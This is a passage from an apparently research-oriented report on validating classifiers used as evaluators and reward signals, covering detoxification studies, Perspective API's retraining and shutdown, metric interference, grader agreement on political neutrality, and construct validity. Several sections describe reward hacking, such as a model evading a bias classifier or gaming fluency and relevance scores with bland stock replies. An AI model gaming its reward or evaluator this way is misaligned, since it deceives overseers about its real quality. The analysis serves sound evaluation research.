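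Perspective then served as the automatic evaluator. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 87% | 44% |
| BERT filter on the output | 31% | 5% |
| Strictest filtering of training data | 41% | 17% |
| Both | 8% | 1% |

Some of these figures are circular in the same way as Deng and Ji's, because the training-data filter also used Perspective. The figures for the BERT filter alone avoid this problem, although the BERT filter and Perspective were both trained on online comments.

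For the human check, at least three annotators rated each of 300 continuations per method. The average human toxicity rating fell along with Perspective's average, and the methods ranked in nearly the same order on both. This is good evidence that optimising against an imperfect classifier can bring a real improvement.

However, individual scores became much less trustworthy. Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, the share that people also found toxic dropped as the interventions grew stronger, and after the strongest ones most were false positives. Part of this drop is the usual fall in precision when toxic texts become rare, but the errors were also systematic. Of the continuations that scored above 0.5 after the strictest data filtering, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

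These errors overestimated the remaining toxicity, whereas reward hacking would make Perspective underestimate it. They still matter for further training because, once most high-scoring texts are harmless, a model can lower its score mainly by avoiding harmless texts, such as those that mention gay people.

Welbl and colleagues found signs of such avoidance. They measured loss, which is higher when a model gives a text less probability. Loss on Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors was almost identical (3.414 and 3.412) before they filtered the training data, but filtering raised it more for the sentences about women. Loss also rose more for text about marginalised ethnic groups than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White-aligned English, although it was already much higher for the African American English tweets.

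Average loss can also miss this kind of damage. Welbl and colleagues prove that an output filter that accepts at least a share ε of samples raises the loss per token on a text of *n* tokens by at most ln(1/ε)/*n*. For an acceptance rate of 1% and a text of 50 tokens, this limit is only 0.09. It holds even if the filter rejects every text about female actors.

The evaluator's errors also distorted a comparison between groups. After data filtering, Perspective found at least one toxic continuation for 22% of prompts in African American English and 14% of those in White-aligned English. When people rated 100 continuations for each dialect, the average toxicity scores were 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error. Without the human ratings, a researcher would have reported a dialect gap in the model's behaviour that may have come from the classifier.

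### When other judges agree

Human raters also confirmed an improvement in another detoxification study. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) steered GPT-2 with two small language models, one trained on toxic comments and the other on non-toxic ones. By Perspective's scores, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 52% to 13%. In pairwise comparisons, with three raters per pair, people judged the steered model less toxic than GPT-2 10% more often than the reverse. The two results are on different scales because the raters compared single continuations, and most single continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless whichever model wrote them. The human result therefore confirms that toxicity fell, but not by how much.

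Changing the judge can alter a ranking, however. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes a system for rewriting toxic sentences politely, which ranked first in several languages under a competition's official automatic score. When the organisers rescored all entries with a language model as judge, the system came third in both groups of languages. The change was modest, since its average under the new judge across all fifteen languages would still have placed it second, just ahead of two other teams.

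### Why a related metric is not an independent check

A natural remedy is to train with one metric and evaluate with another. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this in machine translation, where automatic metrics are unusually well developed. The paper uses the term "metric interference" for using the same or a related metric both to shape a system's output and to evaluate it.

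In one experiment, a translation model produced 20 candidates for each sentence, and a metric picked the candidate most similar, on average, to the others. COMET and BLEURT are neural networks that score translations. MetricX is another, which estimates errors. The older chrF counts sequences of letters that a translation shares with a human one. These are the results for English to Chinese:

| Method of choosing the translation | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF |
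|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable word at each step | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
| COMET picks from 20 candidates | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT picks from 20 candidates | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 | 38.91 |

Each metric gave its highest score to the translations it was used to choose. MetricX scores also improved in both cases, while chrF scores fell sharply. The disagreement alone does not show which metric is right, and chrF is a weak guide to quality. Earlier studies with human raters found that choosing translations this way does improve them, but the metric used to choose them exaggerates the gain.

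Pombal and colleagues show the exaggeration by comparing individual translations. When translations were selected with COMET, those with no change in chrF still gained almost 2 COMET points on average. Without interference, a gain of that size between two systems would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time. COMET scores also rose relative to chrF when translations were selected with BLEURT, though by less. Pombal and colleagues found the same distortion when they compared COMET with human scores.

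The model of random errors explains why a related metric removes only part of the distortion. Suppose both metrics equal quality plus an error with variance s², and the two errors have a correlation of *c*. If selection raises the first metric by one point, then on average

- quality rises by 1 / (1 + s²);
- the second metric rises by (1 + *c*s²) / (1 + s²).

With s² = 1 and *c* = 0.5, the real gain is 0.5 points, but the gain on the second metric is 0.75 points. The two are equal only if *c* is zero.

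In a 2024 translation competition, one system used COMET to pick its translations. The organisers' automatic ranking used two other neural metrics, but it still put this system first in all eleven language pairs, which the human ranking did not. Pombal and colleagues checked how well various metrics reproduced the human comparisons involving this system. COMET scored 0.828 out of 1 and the other neural metrics about 0.82, so switching to them did not improve agreement with the human judgements.

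One proposed correction trains a statistical model to predict COMET scores from the other metrics, using translations that COMET did not influence, and replaces the inflated scores with the model's predictions. In the main test, the correction was no better than COMET overall (0.828) and slightly better among the strongest systems. With a better choice of metrics and training systems, it reached 0.866.

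Interference was weaker when a metric was used only to select training data. In those experiments, most metrics agreed that the filtered data produced better translations than random data. Like data selection, reward training affects outputs indirectly, because the classifier shapes the model's weights and does not pick its final replies. But Deng and Ji applied their classifier throughout training, so interference could be worse in their case than with data filtering. Pombal and colleagues did not test reward training.

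### Combining several classifiers

Researchers can also train against the average score of several classifiers, so that a reply that fools one of them gains less. Afrin and Shihab work out how much this helps. If J classifiers have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × [1 + (J − 1)ρ] / J

Averaging five classifiers with uncorrelated errors cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single classifier's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts the variance only to 60%, equivalent to about 1.7 independent classifiers. At that correlation, adding more classifiers can never reduce the variance below that of two independent ones.

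Classifiers that all make the same mistake agree with each other, so checking for disagreement does not detect shared errors. Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can detect such a mistake from the scores alone. When every classifier scores a certain kind of reply highly, the replies may be excellent and the scores correct, or the replies may be mediocre and every classifier may overrate them by the same amount. The scores would be identical in both cases, so only evidence from outside the ensemble can tell them apart.

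In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. Ensembles worked better when their members already differed in pretraining, but all members still shared some failures. If Deng and Ji trained ten copies of their classifier with different random seeds, averaging the scores would reduce the effect of chance differences between training runs. All ten would still have learned from the same chatbot-written texts and the same labels. A classifier built on a different pretrained model, with other annotators' labels for texts from other sources, would probably help more than the nine extra copies.

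### Human ratings

Human raters provide outside evidence that an ensemble lacks. To check reward training, they could rate replies from the original and trained models without knowing which model wrote each one, but a random sample may contain few informative cases. Welbl and colleagues therefore had annotators rate extra continuations with high toxicity scores, then weighted the ratings to restore the original proportions. A check for reward hacking would instead oversample replies that the classifier scores as safe, because successful exploits receive those scores.

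Human ratings contain errors as well. Welbl and colleagues' annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha of only about 0.49. If researchers calculate the classifiers' errors against one noisy set of ratings, the noise in those ratings looks exactly like a mistake that all the classifiers share. Afrin and Shihab show that using two sets of ratings with independent errors solves this problem.

A policy can also exploit human raters if their judgements are the reward. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Human ratings in a final check are safer because the policy has not trained on them. They would lose this advantage if researchers repeatedly adjusted the training to raise those ratings.

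### What the rise from 0.74 to 0.93 supports

If Deng and Ji's fairness figures came from the classifier, training raised Llama's average classifier score by 0.19. To see how much of that increase could be error, suppose for simplicity that the classifier scores every reply 0 or 1. In the worst case below, Llama becomes no fairer and only replaces discriminatory replies that the classifier detects with ones it misses.

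| Type of reply | Original model | Trained model, worst case | Trained model, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 74% | 74% | 92.9% |
| Discriminatory, caught by the classifier | 25.9% | 7% | 7% |
| Discriminatory, missed by the classifier | 0.1% | 19% | 0.1% |
| Average score | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The classifier is 99.9% accurate on the original model's replies, and 81% accurate on the trained model's in the worst case. The smallest KL divergence that allows this change is

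0.19 × ln(0.19 / 0.001) + 0.07 × ln(0.07 / 0.259) ≈ 0.91 nats

The neutral replies add nothing to the shift because their share stays the same. The shift is small, slightly less than picking the best of six replies would cause. Even a near-perfect validation score on Llama's own replies would therefore not rule out the worst case.

The best case needs a KL divergence of only about 0.12 nats, because the original model already writes plenty of neutral replies and training only has to make them more common. Limited training is more likely to produce this case, and Deng and Ji's training was fairly light, with four passes over a few thousand prompts at most and updates to a small set of added weights. Early optimisation also brought real gains in Gao and colleagues' experiments. However, their reward models were trained on the policy's own replies, whereas Deng and Ji's classifier was trained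 on other chatbots' texts and may have been less accurate on Llama's from the start.

Deng and Ji do not report the KL divergence between the two models, although they could calculate it without new labels. A value of 0.3 nats, for example, would rule out the worst case in the table, but not a case in which the original model already wrote the kind of reply the classifier misses more often.

The fluency and relevance scores are less reassuring than they seem, because the reward also included both qualities. If Deng and Ji evaluated them with the same formulas, all three of their results suffer from metric interference. Relevance was the similarity between the prompt and the reply, which a model can raise by restating the question. Fluency was the probability that a small language model assigned to the text, which tends to be high for bland, predictable sentences. A model that learned to repeat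 the topic and add a stock remark about respecting everyone could score well on all three measures. Its replies might be neutral, but they would be of little use to someone with a serious question about a province.

The trained model probably writes fewer openly discriminatory replies of the kind in the classifier's training data. The figures do not show how much fairer it became, or whether subtler prejudice replaced some of the open kind.

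## Classifiers in long use as measuring instruments

Deng and Ji built their classifier for a single study. Other classifiers stay in use for years, and many people who had no part in building or validating them come to rely on them. The best-documented case is Perspective, the toxicity classifier in several of the studies above.

### From comment moderation to research standard

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. Other programs send text to Perspective through an API, and it scores each text from 0 to 1 for toxicity and, separately, for related attributes such as threats and insults. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that would probably make people leave a conversation.

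*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how Perspective, a moderation tool, became a research standard. It was free and fast, covered 18 languages, and came from a well-known company that documented it better than most. In 2020, Gehman and colleagues used it to build RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentences, each split into a prompt and a continuation. To test a language model, researchers have it continue the prompts and score its continuations with Perspective. HELM, a public benchmark that ranks language models, later adopted this test. By then, researchers needed Perspective to compare a new model with the old ones, which gave them a reason to choose it whether or not it was the best tool.

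Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers tested it against labelled data in 83 of them, critiqued it in 18, and used it as a measuring instrument in the other 140. Of those 140 papers, 50 measured toxicity in online discussions, 29 filtered training data for language models, and 61 evaluated language models. One person sorted the papers, and a language model given the same excerpts chose the same type of use only 80% of the time, so the split is approximate.

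Hartmann and colleagues argue that the 83 tests could not validate Perspective as a measure of toxicity. Some tests compared its scores with labels for a different construct, such as hate speech. Others used toxicity labels that usually came from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data, so agreement showed only that Perspective followed that scheme. Their argument is a little too strict, because Cronbach and Meehl would count agreement with a related measure as part of the evidence. But the annotation scheme did not match Jigsaw's own definition, under which a toxic comment is both rude and likely to make people leave. Annotators could label a comment toxic if it met either condition, so a rude joke that nobody minds could count as toxic.

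The scores are also hard to interpret because Jigsaw normalised them on a set in which half the texts were toxic, and their meaning, like that of precision, depends on how common toxic texts are. A score that corresponds to a 90% chance of toxicity in that set would correspond to a chance of only about 8% on a website where 1% of comments are toxic.

Many researchers went on to use Perspective to measure other constructs. Its F1 against human labels of toxicity was 0.79 on the news-site comments that TeBlunthuis and colleagues used. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of Congress in which its F1 against human labels of political incivility was at most 0.33, whatever cut-off the researchers chose. They also cite a case in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

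### The same texts scored again

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time. Users could not choose which version scored their texts, and Jigsaw warned that it could not announce every update. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured how this retraining affected published results in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). In February 2023 they rescored RealToxicityPrompts, whose published scores dated from before September 2020. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). Only 232 prompts moved from non-toxic to toxic.

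Many of the changes look like corrections. The old version scored "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" at 0.84, and the new one scored it at 0.11. The new version also flagged some compound obscenities that the old one missed.

The 46% probably overstates the change for ordinary text. Gehman and colleagues had chosen the sentences by their old scores, taking 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. Highly toxic sentences are rare, so the top quarter probably included many harmless ones that the old version overrated. Almost any better version would score those lower. After rescoring, only 5,228 sentences remained in that quarter.

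The updates also affected comparisons between language models. HELM had added its 37 models at different times and kept the scores from each date. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs in April 2023, less than six months after the benchmark's launch, the share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models. Altogether 24 models changed rank, some only because others had overtaken them. The least toxic models hardly moved, but scores in the middle of the ranking were so close that OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, where first place means least toxic, when its share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

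Such changes can be mistaken for progress. Expected maximum toxicity, a common measure, is the average across prompts of the highest score among 25 continuations. Pozzobon (2023), in a summary of the same title, reports that GPT-3's figure on toxic prompts fell from 0.75 to 0.62 although its text had not changed. UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, had a published figure of 33.2%, but rescoring the same outputs a few months later gave 23.6%. A new method no better than UDDIA could therefore have appeared almost ten points better if its new score was compared with the published 33.2%.

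### Why a validation score belongs to one version

An accuracy or F1 describes one fixed way of assigning labels to texts, and retraining replaces it with another. Suppose the old version had accuracy *a* on a set of texts, and the new version gives a different yes-or-no answer on a share *d* of them. Then

*a* − *d* ≤ new accuracy ≤ *a* + *d*

On RealToxicityPrompts, *d* was about 0.10. If the old version had been 92% accurate on those prompts, the new one could be anywhere from 82% accurate, if every changed answer was a new mistake, to 98% accurate, if the changes corrected all the old mistakes and introduced new ones on 2% of the prompts. Only testing the new version against labels would narrow the range.

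Researchers who own their classifier, as Deng and Ji do, can avoid this by freezing it. But a frozen classifier becomes outdated as people invent new slurs and coded expressions. A validation score from 2026 would then be weak evidence of how accurately the classifier labels texts from 2030, even though the classifier had not changed.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control scores have changed, they should rescore every earlier model. Rescoring the control set detects changes in the classifier, but detecting changes in the language requires new texts with new human labels.

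### The closure of Perspective

The control-set method works only while the classifier is still running. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stop after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw is not offering direct help with migration. After that date, nobody will be able to use Perspective to rescore old outputs or to score a new model on the same scale as the old ones.

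Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can compare a successor's scores on those texts with Perspective's, but they cannot use the archive to score new texts. The obvious replacements share some of Perspective's problems. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it reproduces Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI may change the model behind its moderation classifier without changing the classifier's name.

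Hartmann and colleagues conclude that researchers should build and govern their own instruments, partly because evaluation with Perspective was circular. Developers used Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the resulting models, so the grades could not show what the filter had wrongly removed. Welbl and colleagues found false positives after detoxification, which is consistent with this account, but Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how strong the effect is across the field.

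They also point out that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, including its own evidence of bias. Its long list of known failures therefore does not show that it was worse than closed competitors. Perspective flags African American English too often, but Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were, so outsiders cannot tell whether the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts caused the problem. Sap and colleagues could identify one such cause in their own data because they varied the instructions in an experiment.

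### How AI developers measure political neutrality

Perspective at least gave many researchers a common scale, whereas each developer measures political neutrality on its own scale. Developers do this with general-purpose language models that follow written grading instructions. These models are usually called graders or judges.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five ways in which a reply can be biased. It can dismiss the user's viewpoint, amplify it, present political opinions as the model's own, cover only one side of a question, or refuse to answer without good reason. The test has about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five political slants each. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models tested, scores each reply from 0 (no bias) to 1. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107 for two older models and says its GPT-5 models reduced bias by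 about 30%. OpenAI checked the grader using reference replies it had created to illustrate objectivity, and even these did not score zero. It gives no figure for how often the grader agrees with people.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that gives a model 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, such as one to argue for a Democratic healthcare policy and one to argue for a Republican policy. A pair counts as even-handed if both replies are helpful and similar in depth, engagement and evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the pairs and scored Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97%, Grok 4 at 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 at 95%, itself at 94%, GPT-5 at 89% and Llama 4 at 66%, so it did not obviously favour Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *election safeguards update* reports 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. According to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness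 Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, Anthropic reported 99% for its Claude 5.5 models in October 2026.

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) divide the property in two. They ask a model to praise and to criticise 50 matched pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. Sentiment Consistency is high when the model's rhetoric and framing are the same for both sides. Helpfulness Consistency is high when its replies are direct and substantive. Despite its name, Helpfulness Consistency is an average of grades given to each reply separately.

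| Measure | What a neutral model does | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Avoids five kinds of bias in each reply | GPT-5 thinking |
| Anthropic, even-handedness | Helps both sides equally well | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Phan and colleagues, Sentiment Consistency | Uses the same rhetoric for both sides | GPT-5.5 |
| Phan and colleagues, Helpfulness Consistency | Gives substantive help to whoever asks | GPT-5.5 |
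| Stray and colleagues | Wins high and equal approval from both sides | 7,434 people |

A model that answered every political request with the same two sentences about how complex the issue is would do very well on Sentiment Consistency and badly on Helpfulness Consistency. Under OpenAI's definition, it would avoid most kinds of bias, though some of its answers might count as refusals. If everybody found it equally useless, its approval would be equal on both sides, but not high.

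### Graders that agree with each other

Anthropic reports that, when grading even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94% of pairs and with GPT-5 on 92%. In a similar exercise with human graders, agreement was 85%. Anthropic takes this to show that models are more consistent than people. These figures concern reliability and do not show that the models reach the same verdicts as people would.

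Much of the 92% agreement could also arise by chance. The six models' scores average about 90%, and two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only about 0.56, close to the figure for the annotators of Arabic sexism.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 graded a subsample of 250 prompts. Its grades differed most from Claude's for Llama 4, and the disagreements were partly systematic. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked, or in which one side got a noticeably more persuasive answer. Claude failed such pairs. Each grader could apply its own reading of the rubric consistently across reruns, but GPT-5 would be measuring something closer to politeness towards both sides,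 and Claude something closer to equal quality of work.

High average agreement can also hide topics on which graders disagree. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), two language models classified 27,828 answers and gave the same label to 93.9% of them (kappa 0.885). Their ratings of political stance correlated at 0.923 overall, but at only 0.400 on gun control. They agreed on labels least often for climate change, mostly because they differed on whether stating the scientific consensus as fact counts as taking a position. People could disagree about this too, and making graders more consistent would not resolve the question.

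Agreement with people seems to be lower, though the evidence is thin. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three volunteers rated the political lean of 100 replies. Their average rating correlated at 0.626 with the average of three language-model judges, so the judges' average explains about 39% of the variation in the volunteers' average. This was a hard test because the researchers deliberately chose replies from the condition in which the judges agreed with each other least.

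### When the definition or the grader changes

Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's public test alongside their own two measures, with GPT-5.5 as grader.

| Model | Even-handedness | Helpfulness Consistency | Sentiment Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 72.8% | 40.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 64.3% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 76.3% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 78.8% | 33.2% |
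| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 71.5% | 25.2% |

A developer could correctly describe Claude Opus 4.7 as 90% even-handed or as 39% consistent. The two scales are not equivalent, so the size of the gap means little, but the measures also rank models differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro comes first on Helpfulness Consistency and fourth on the other two.

The choice of measure also affects whether a change looks like an improvement. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website, Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

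Changing the judge shifted the results as well. GPT-5.5's Sentiment Consistency was 41.7% with Claude Opus 4.7 as judge and 26.8% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 scored higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro under three judges and lower under the fourth. Larger differences were more stable. A small model that Phan and colleagues had trained to be consistent came first under all four judges.

Human ratings give different results again. Stray and colleagues converted people's approval of AI replies to a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's ordinary replies averaged 0.72 among people on the liberal side of an issue and 0.60 among those on the conservative side, the widest gap of the five models tested. Grok 4.1 had the narrowest, at 0.61 and 0.60, but only because liberals liked it less than they liked the other models. Claude Opus 4.6 had a wider gap than Grok, at 0.70 and 0.64, yet both sides approved of it more.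 Stray and colleagues criticise the developers' tests for being opaque and leaving out human evaluations. The criticism of opacity applies more to OpenAI, which published only simplified grading instructions, than to Anthropic, which released its prompts and grading instructions.

Some tests ask models for their own political choices. Convovo, a research and design studio, told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US midterm races without hedging. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface, which does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The instruction also ruled out balanced answers. Developers score balanced answers highly in their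 tests, so a model could do well on those tests and still make lopsided choices here.

Even tests of political choices can disagree. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss political questionnaire, and their answers agreed more with left-wing members of parliament than with right-wing ones. He then put 48 real Swiss referenda to nine leading models, and their votes did not show the same leftward lean. Two of the models voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, rejecting progressive and conservative ones at similar rates. A researcher who scored those votes only on a left-right scale would have missed that these two models were mainly avoiding change.

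The questions themselves can also bias the score. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) counts 36 right-leaning and 20 left-leaning statements in the Political Compass Test, a popular questionnaire. Anyone who tends to agree with statements will therefore score too far to the right. This flaw cannot explain why models score well to the left, but it makes their distance from the centre unreliable.

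These records rarely show why two figures differ. Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness in Anthropic's test, and Grok 4.3 scored 53% when Phan and colleagues ran the public version. Both the model and the grader had changed. Anthropic had also run Grok 4 with its developer's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and the later test may not have done so. Scoring the same replies with both graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.5, would show how much of the gap came from the change of grader.

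## How researchers validate in practice, and what would be enough

Developers who publish a neutrality score leave out some evidence that is fairly easy to collect. Reviewers have counted how often journal and conference papers report such evidence, and most of the counts are low.

For *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) collected 2,143 papers published in eight leading social science journals between 2022 and September 2025. In 27 of them, researchers had prompted a language model to measure a social concept. These 27 papers contained 50 measurement tasks, nearly all of which involved labelling texts.

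For 38 of the 50 tasks (the paper's text gives 39), researchers compared the model's output with another measure of the same concept, usually human labels. They reported only one kind of validation evidence for 28 tasks and none for 8, so readers had at most one kind for 36 tasks.

The comparisons were sometimes weak too. For 16 tasks, researchers compared the model with another program, in some cases alongside human labels. For eight of the 16, the other program was an off-the-shelf tool such as a word-counting dictionary, and for six of those eight the researchers did not check that the tool worked on their task. One team compared labels on 50 of 68,000 posts. Even if the model had made no errors on those 50, its error rate could still be 6% by the rule of three.

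For 29 tasks, the prompt named the concept in a word or short phrase and did not define it. One team asked a model whether posts were offensive without saying what "offensive" meant. Human annotators can fill such a gap through training and discussion, but nobody can tell whose idea of offensiveness a language model applies.

*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 17 influential language-processing papers from 2020 to 2025 that propose ways to compute abstract social properties. The table shows how many reported each kind of evidence.

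| Evidence | Rigorous | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| A definition of the property | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Consistency of the labels or scores | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Agreement with an independent measure of the property | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Tests that the score does not reflect something else | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| Prediction of an outside outcome | 1 | 3 | 13 |

Li and colleagues define "rigorous" strictly. For instance, they gave a researcher who balanced the topics in a dataset only partial credit for ruling out topic as an explanation. They also don't report checking whether a second coder would have sorted the papers the same way, though they recommend such a check for future work.

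In a draft of *Automated Content Misclassification Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that used trained text classifiers to create 146 variables. Only 18.8% of the studies discussed the possibility that the classifier had mislabelled texts, and only one used a statistical correction.

Reviewers can count only the tests that authors report, and an untested measure can still be good. The counts therefore show that readers often lack the evidence to judge a measure, but not how many measures are wrong. The reviews also cover different practices, with prompted models in the first, mostly scores based on the distance between numerical representations of texts in the second, and older classifiers in the third.

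### How an easy target can raise the score

A researcher also chooses what the classifier should predict, and this choice can affect the validation score. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they turn vague ideas such as the "authenticity" of a student's writing into something a model can predict. The data scientists cared about validity, but they weighed it against simplicity, predictability, portability and the resources they had. If one target was too hard to predict, they might swap it for another.

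Switching to a target that models can predict more easily is often sensible, but it weakens a high validation score as evidence. Suppose a team wants to measure prejudice, finds that no model predicts its labels for subtle prejudice well, and settles for labelling open insults. Its F1 rises because the new target is easier to predict. If the team still calls the result a prejudice score, readers will think it measures more than it does. Fifteen interviews show that data scientists make such trade-offs, but not how often.

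### Convergent and discriminant validity

Agreement between different measures of the same property is evidence of convergent validity. Researchers also need evidence of discriminant validity, meaning that a measure does not agree too closely with measures of other properties. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed checking both together by measuring at least two properties, each by at least two methods, and putting all the correlations in one table.

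They proposed this because a score depends partly on the method of measurement. In a 1934 study they discuss, students rated each other on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and word-association tests were supposed to measure the same four traits. Ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, probably because students who thought well of a classmate rated that person highly on everything. Ratings and test scores for the same trait never correlated above 0.16.

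A classifier meant to measure bias might likewise respond mainly to negative tone. To find out, a researcher could have a panel of people rate several hundred texts for bias and negative tone, then run the bias classifier and a separate tone classifier on the same texts. Here are invented results for two bias classifiers, A and B, tested with the same panel and tone classifier.

| Correlation between | What the two have in common | A | B |
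|---|---|---|---|
| Bias classifier and panel's bias ratings | Property | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Tone classifier and panel's tone ratings | Property | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Bias classifier and panel's tone ratings | Neither | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Tone classifier and panel's bias ratings | Neither | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Bias classifier and tone classifier | Method | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Panel's bias ratings and panel's tone ratings | Method | 0.45 | 0.45 |

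Campbell and Fiske list four requirements. Two methods of measuring the same property should give results that correlate clearly above zero. That correlation should be higher than the correlations between measures that share neither property nor method. It should also be higher than the correlations between different properties measured by the same method. Finally, the properties should correlate with each other in a similar pattern whichever method the researcher uses, though this tests little with fewer than three properties.

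Classifier A meets the first three. Its correlation of 0.70 with the panel's bias ratings is higher than any of the correlations between bias and tone. Classifier B's correlation of 0.60 with the bias ratings would look acceptable by itself, but B correlates more strongly with the panel's tone ratings (0.68) and with the tone classifier (0.80). B would probably give a high bias score to a harsh but fair article about a provincial government and a low score to a cheerful article that repeats a stereotype.

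B does still carry some information about bias. A partial correlation estimates how closely its scores follow the panel's bias ratings among texts that the panel considers equally negative:

(0.60 − 0.68 × 0.45) / √[(1 − 0.68²) × (1 − 0.45²)] = 0.45

The same calculation gives 0.66 for A.

The texts have to include polite prejudice and harsh but fair criticism. If every biased text were hostile and every neutral one friendly, the panel's two ratings would be almost identical and the matrix could not separate A from B. On a validation set like that, both classifiers could have an F1 of 0.997.

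The methods being compared also need to differ. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability and validity as two ends of a continuum, with reliability being agreement between very similar methods and validity being agreement between very different ones. A validation score is closer to the reliability end than it may appear, because the same annotators, following the same instructions, labeled both the training data and the validation data.

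Batzdorfer and Santagiustina published part of a real matrix for the 348 consultation submissions whose writers had also answered a survey. Each row is a language model's rating of the submissions, and each column is the writers' own answer to a survey question.

| Model's rating | Survey: safety | Survey: rights | Survey: explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Rights | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
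| Explainability | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The three values on the diagonal should each be the highest in their row and column, but only the one for rights is. Even that value is only 0.18, compared with 0.16 for explainability, and 348 submissions are far too few to distinguish the two. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina suggest that the model may have been detecting a general level of expressed concern.

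A classifier may also depend on features such as the text's length or topic. Li and colleagues propose testing how well these features predict the classifier's score, and whether adding the score to them improves predictions of human labels. They tried this on a classifier for gratitude in online comments. Length and style explained 2% of the variation in its scores, but topic, measured from the words in each comment, explained 78%. Adding the score to these features raised the ROC AUC for predicting the human labels from 0.966 to 0.983.

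The 78% looks bad but doesn't prove that the classifier is invalid, because words like "thanks" are both a topic and a proper sign of gratitude. Reading the errors helped more, and showed, for example, that the classifier had counted as gratitude a sarcastic "thank you" to someone the writer called ungrateful.

### A validation programme for a bias classifier

Researchers could combine these comparisons with the tests from earlier sections. The programme below shows how, using Deng and Ji's classifier as an example. Its thresholds are only illustrations. Researchers should decide in advance which results would count against the classifier, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards.

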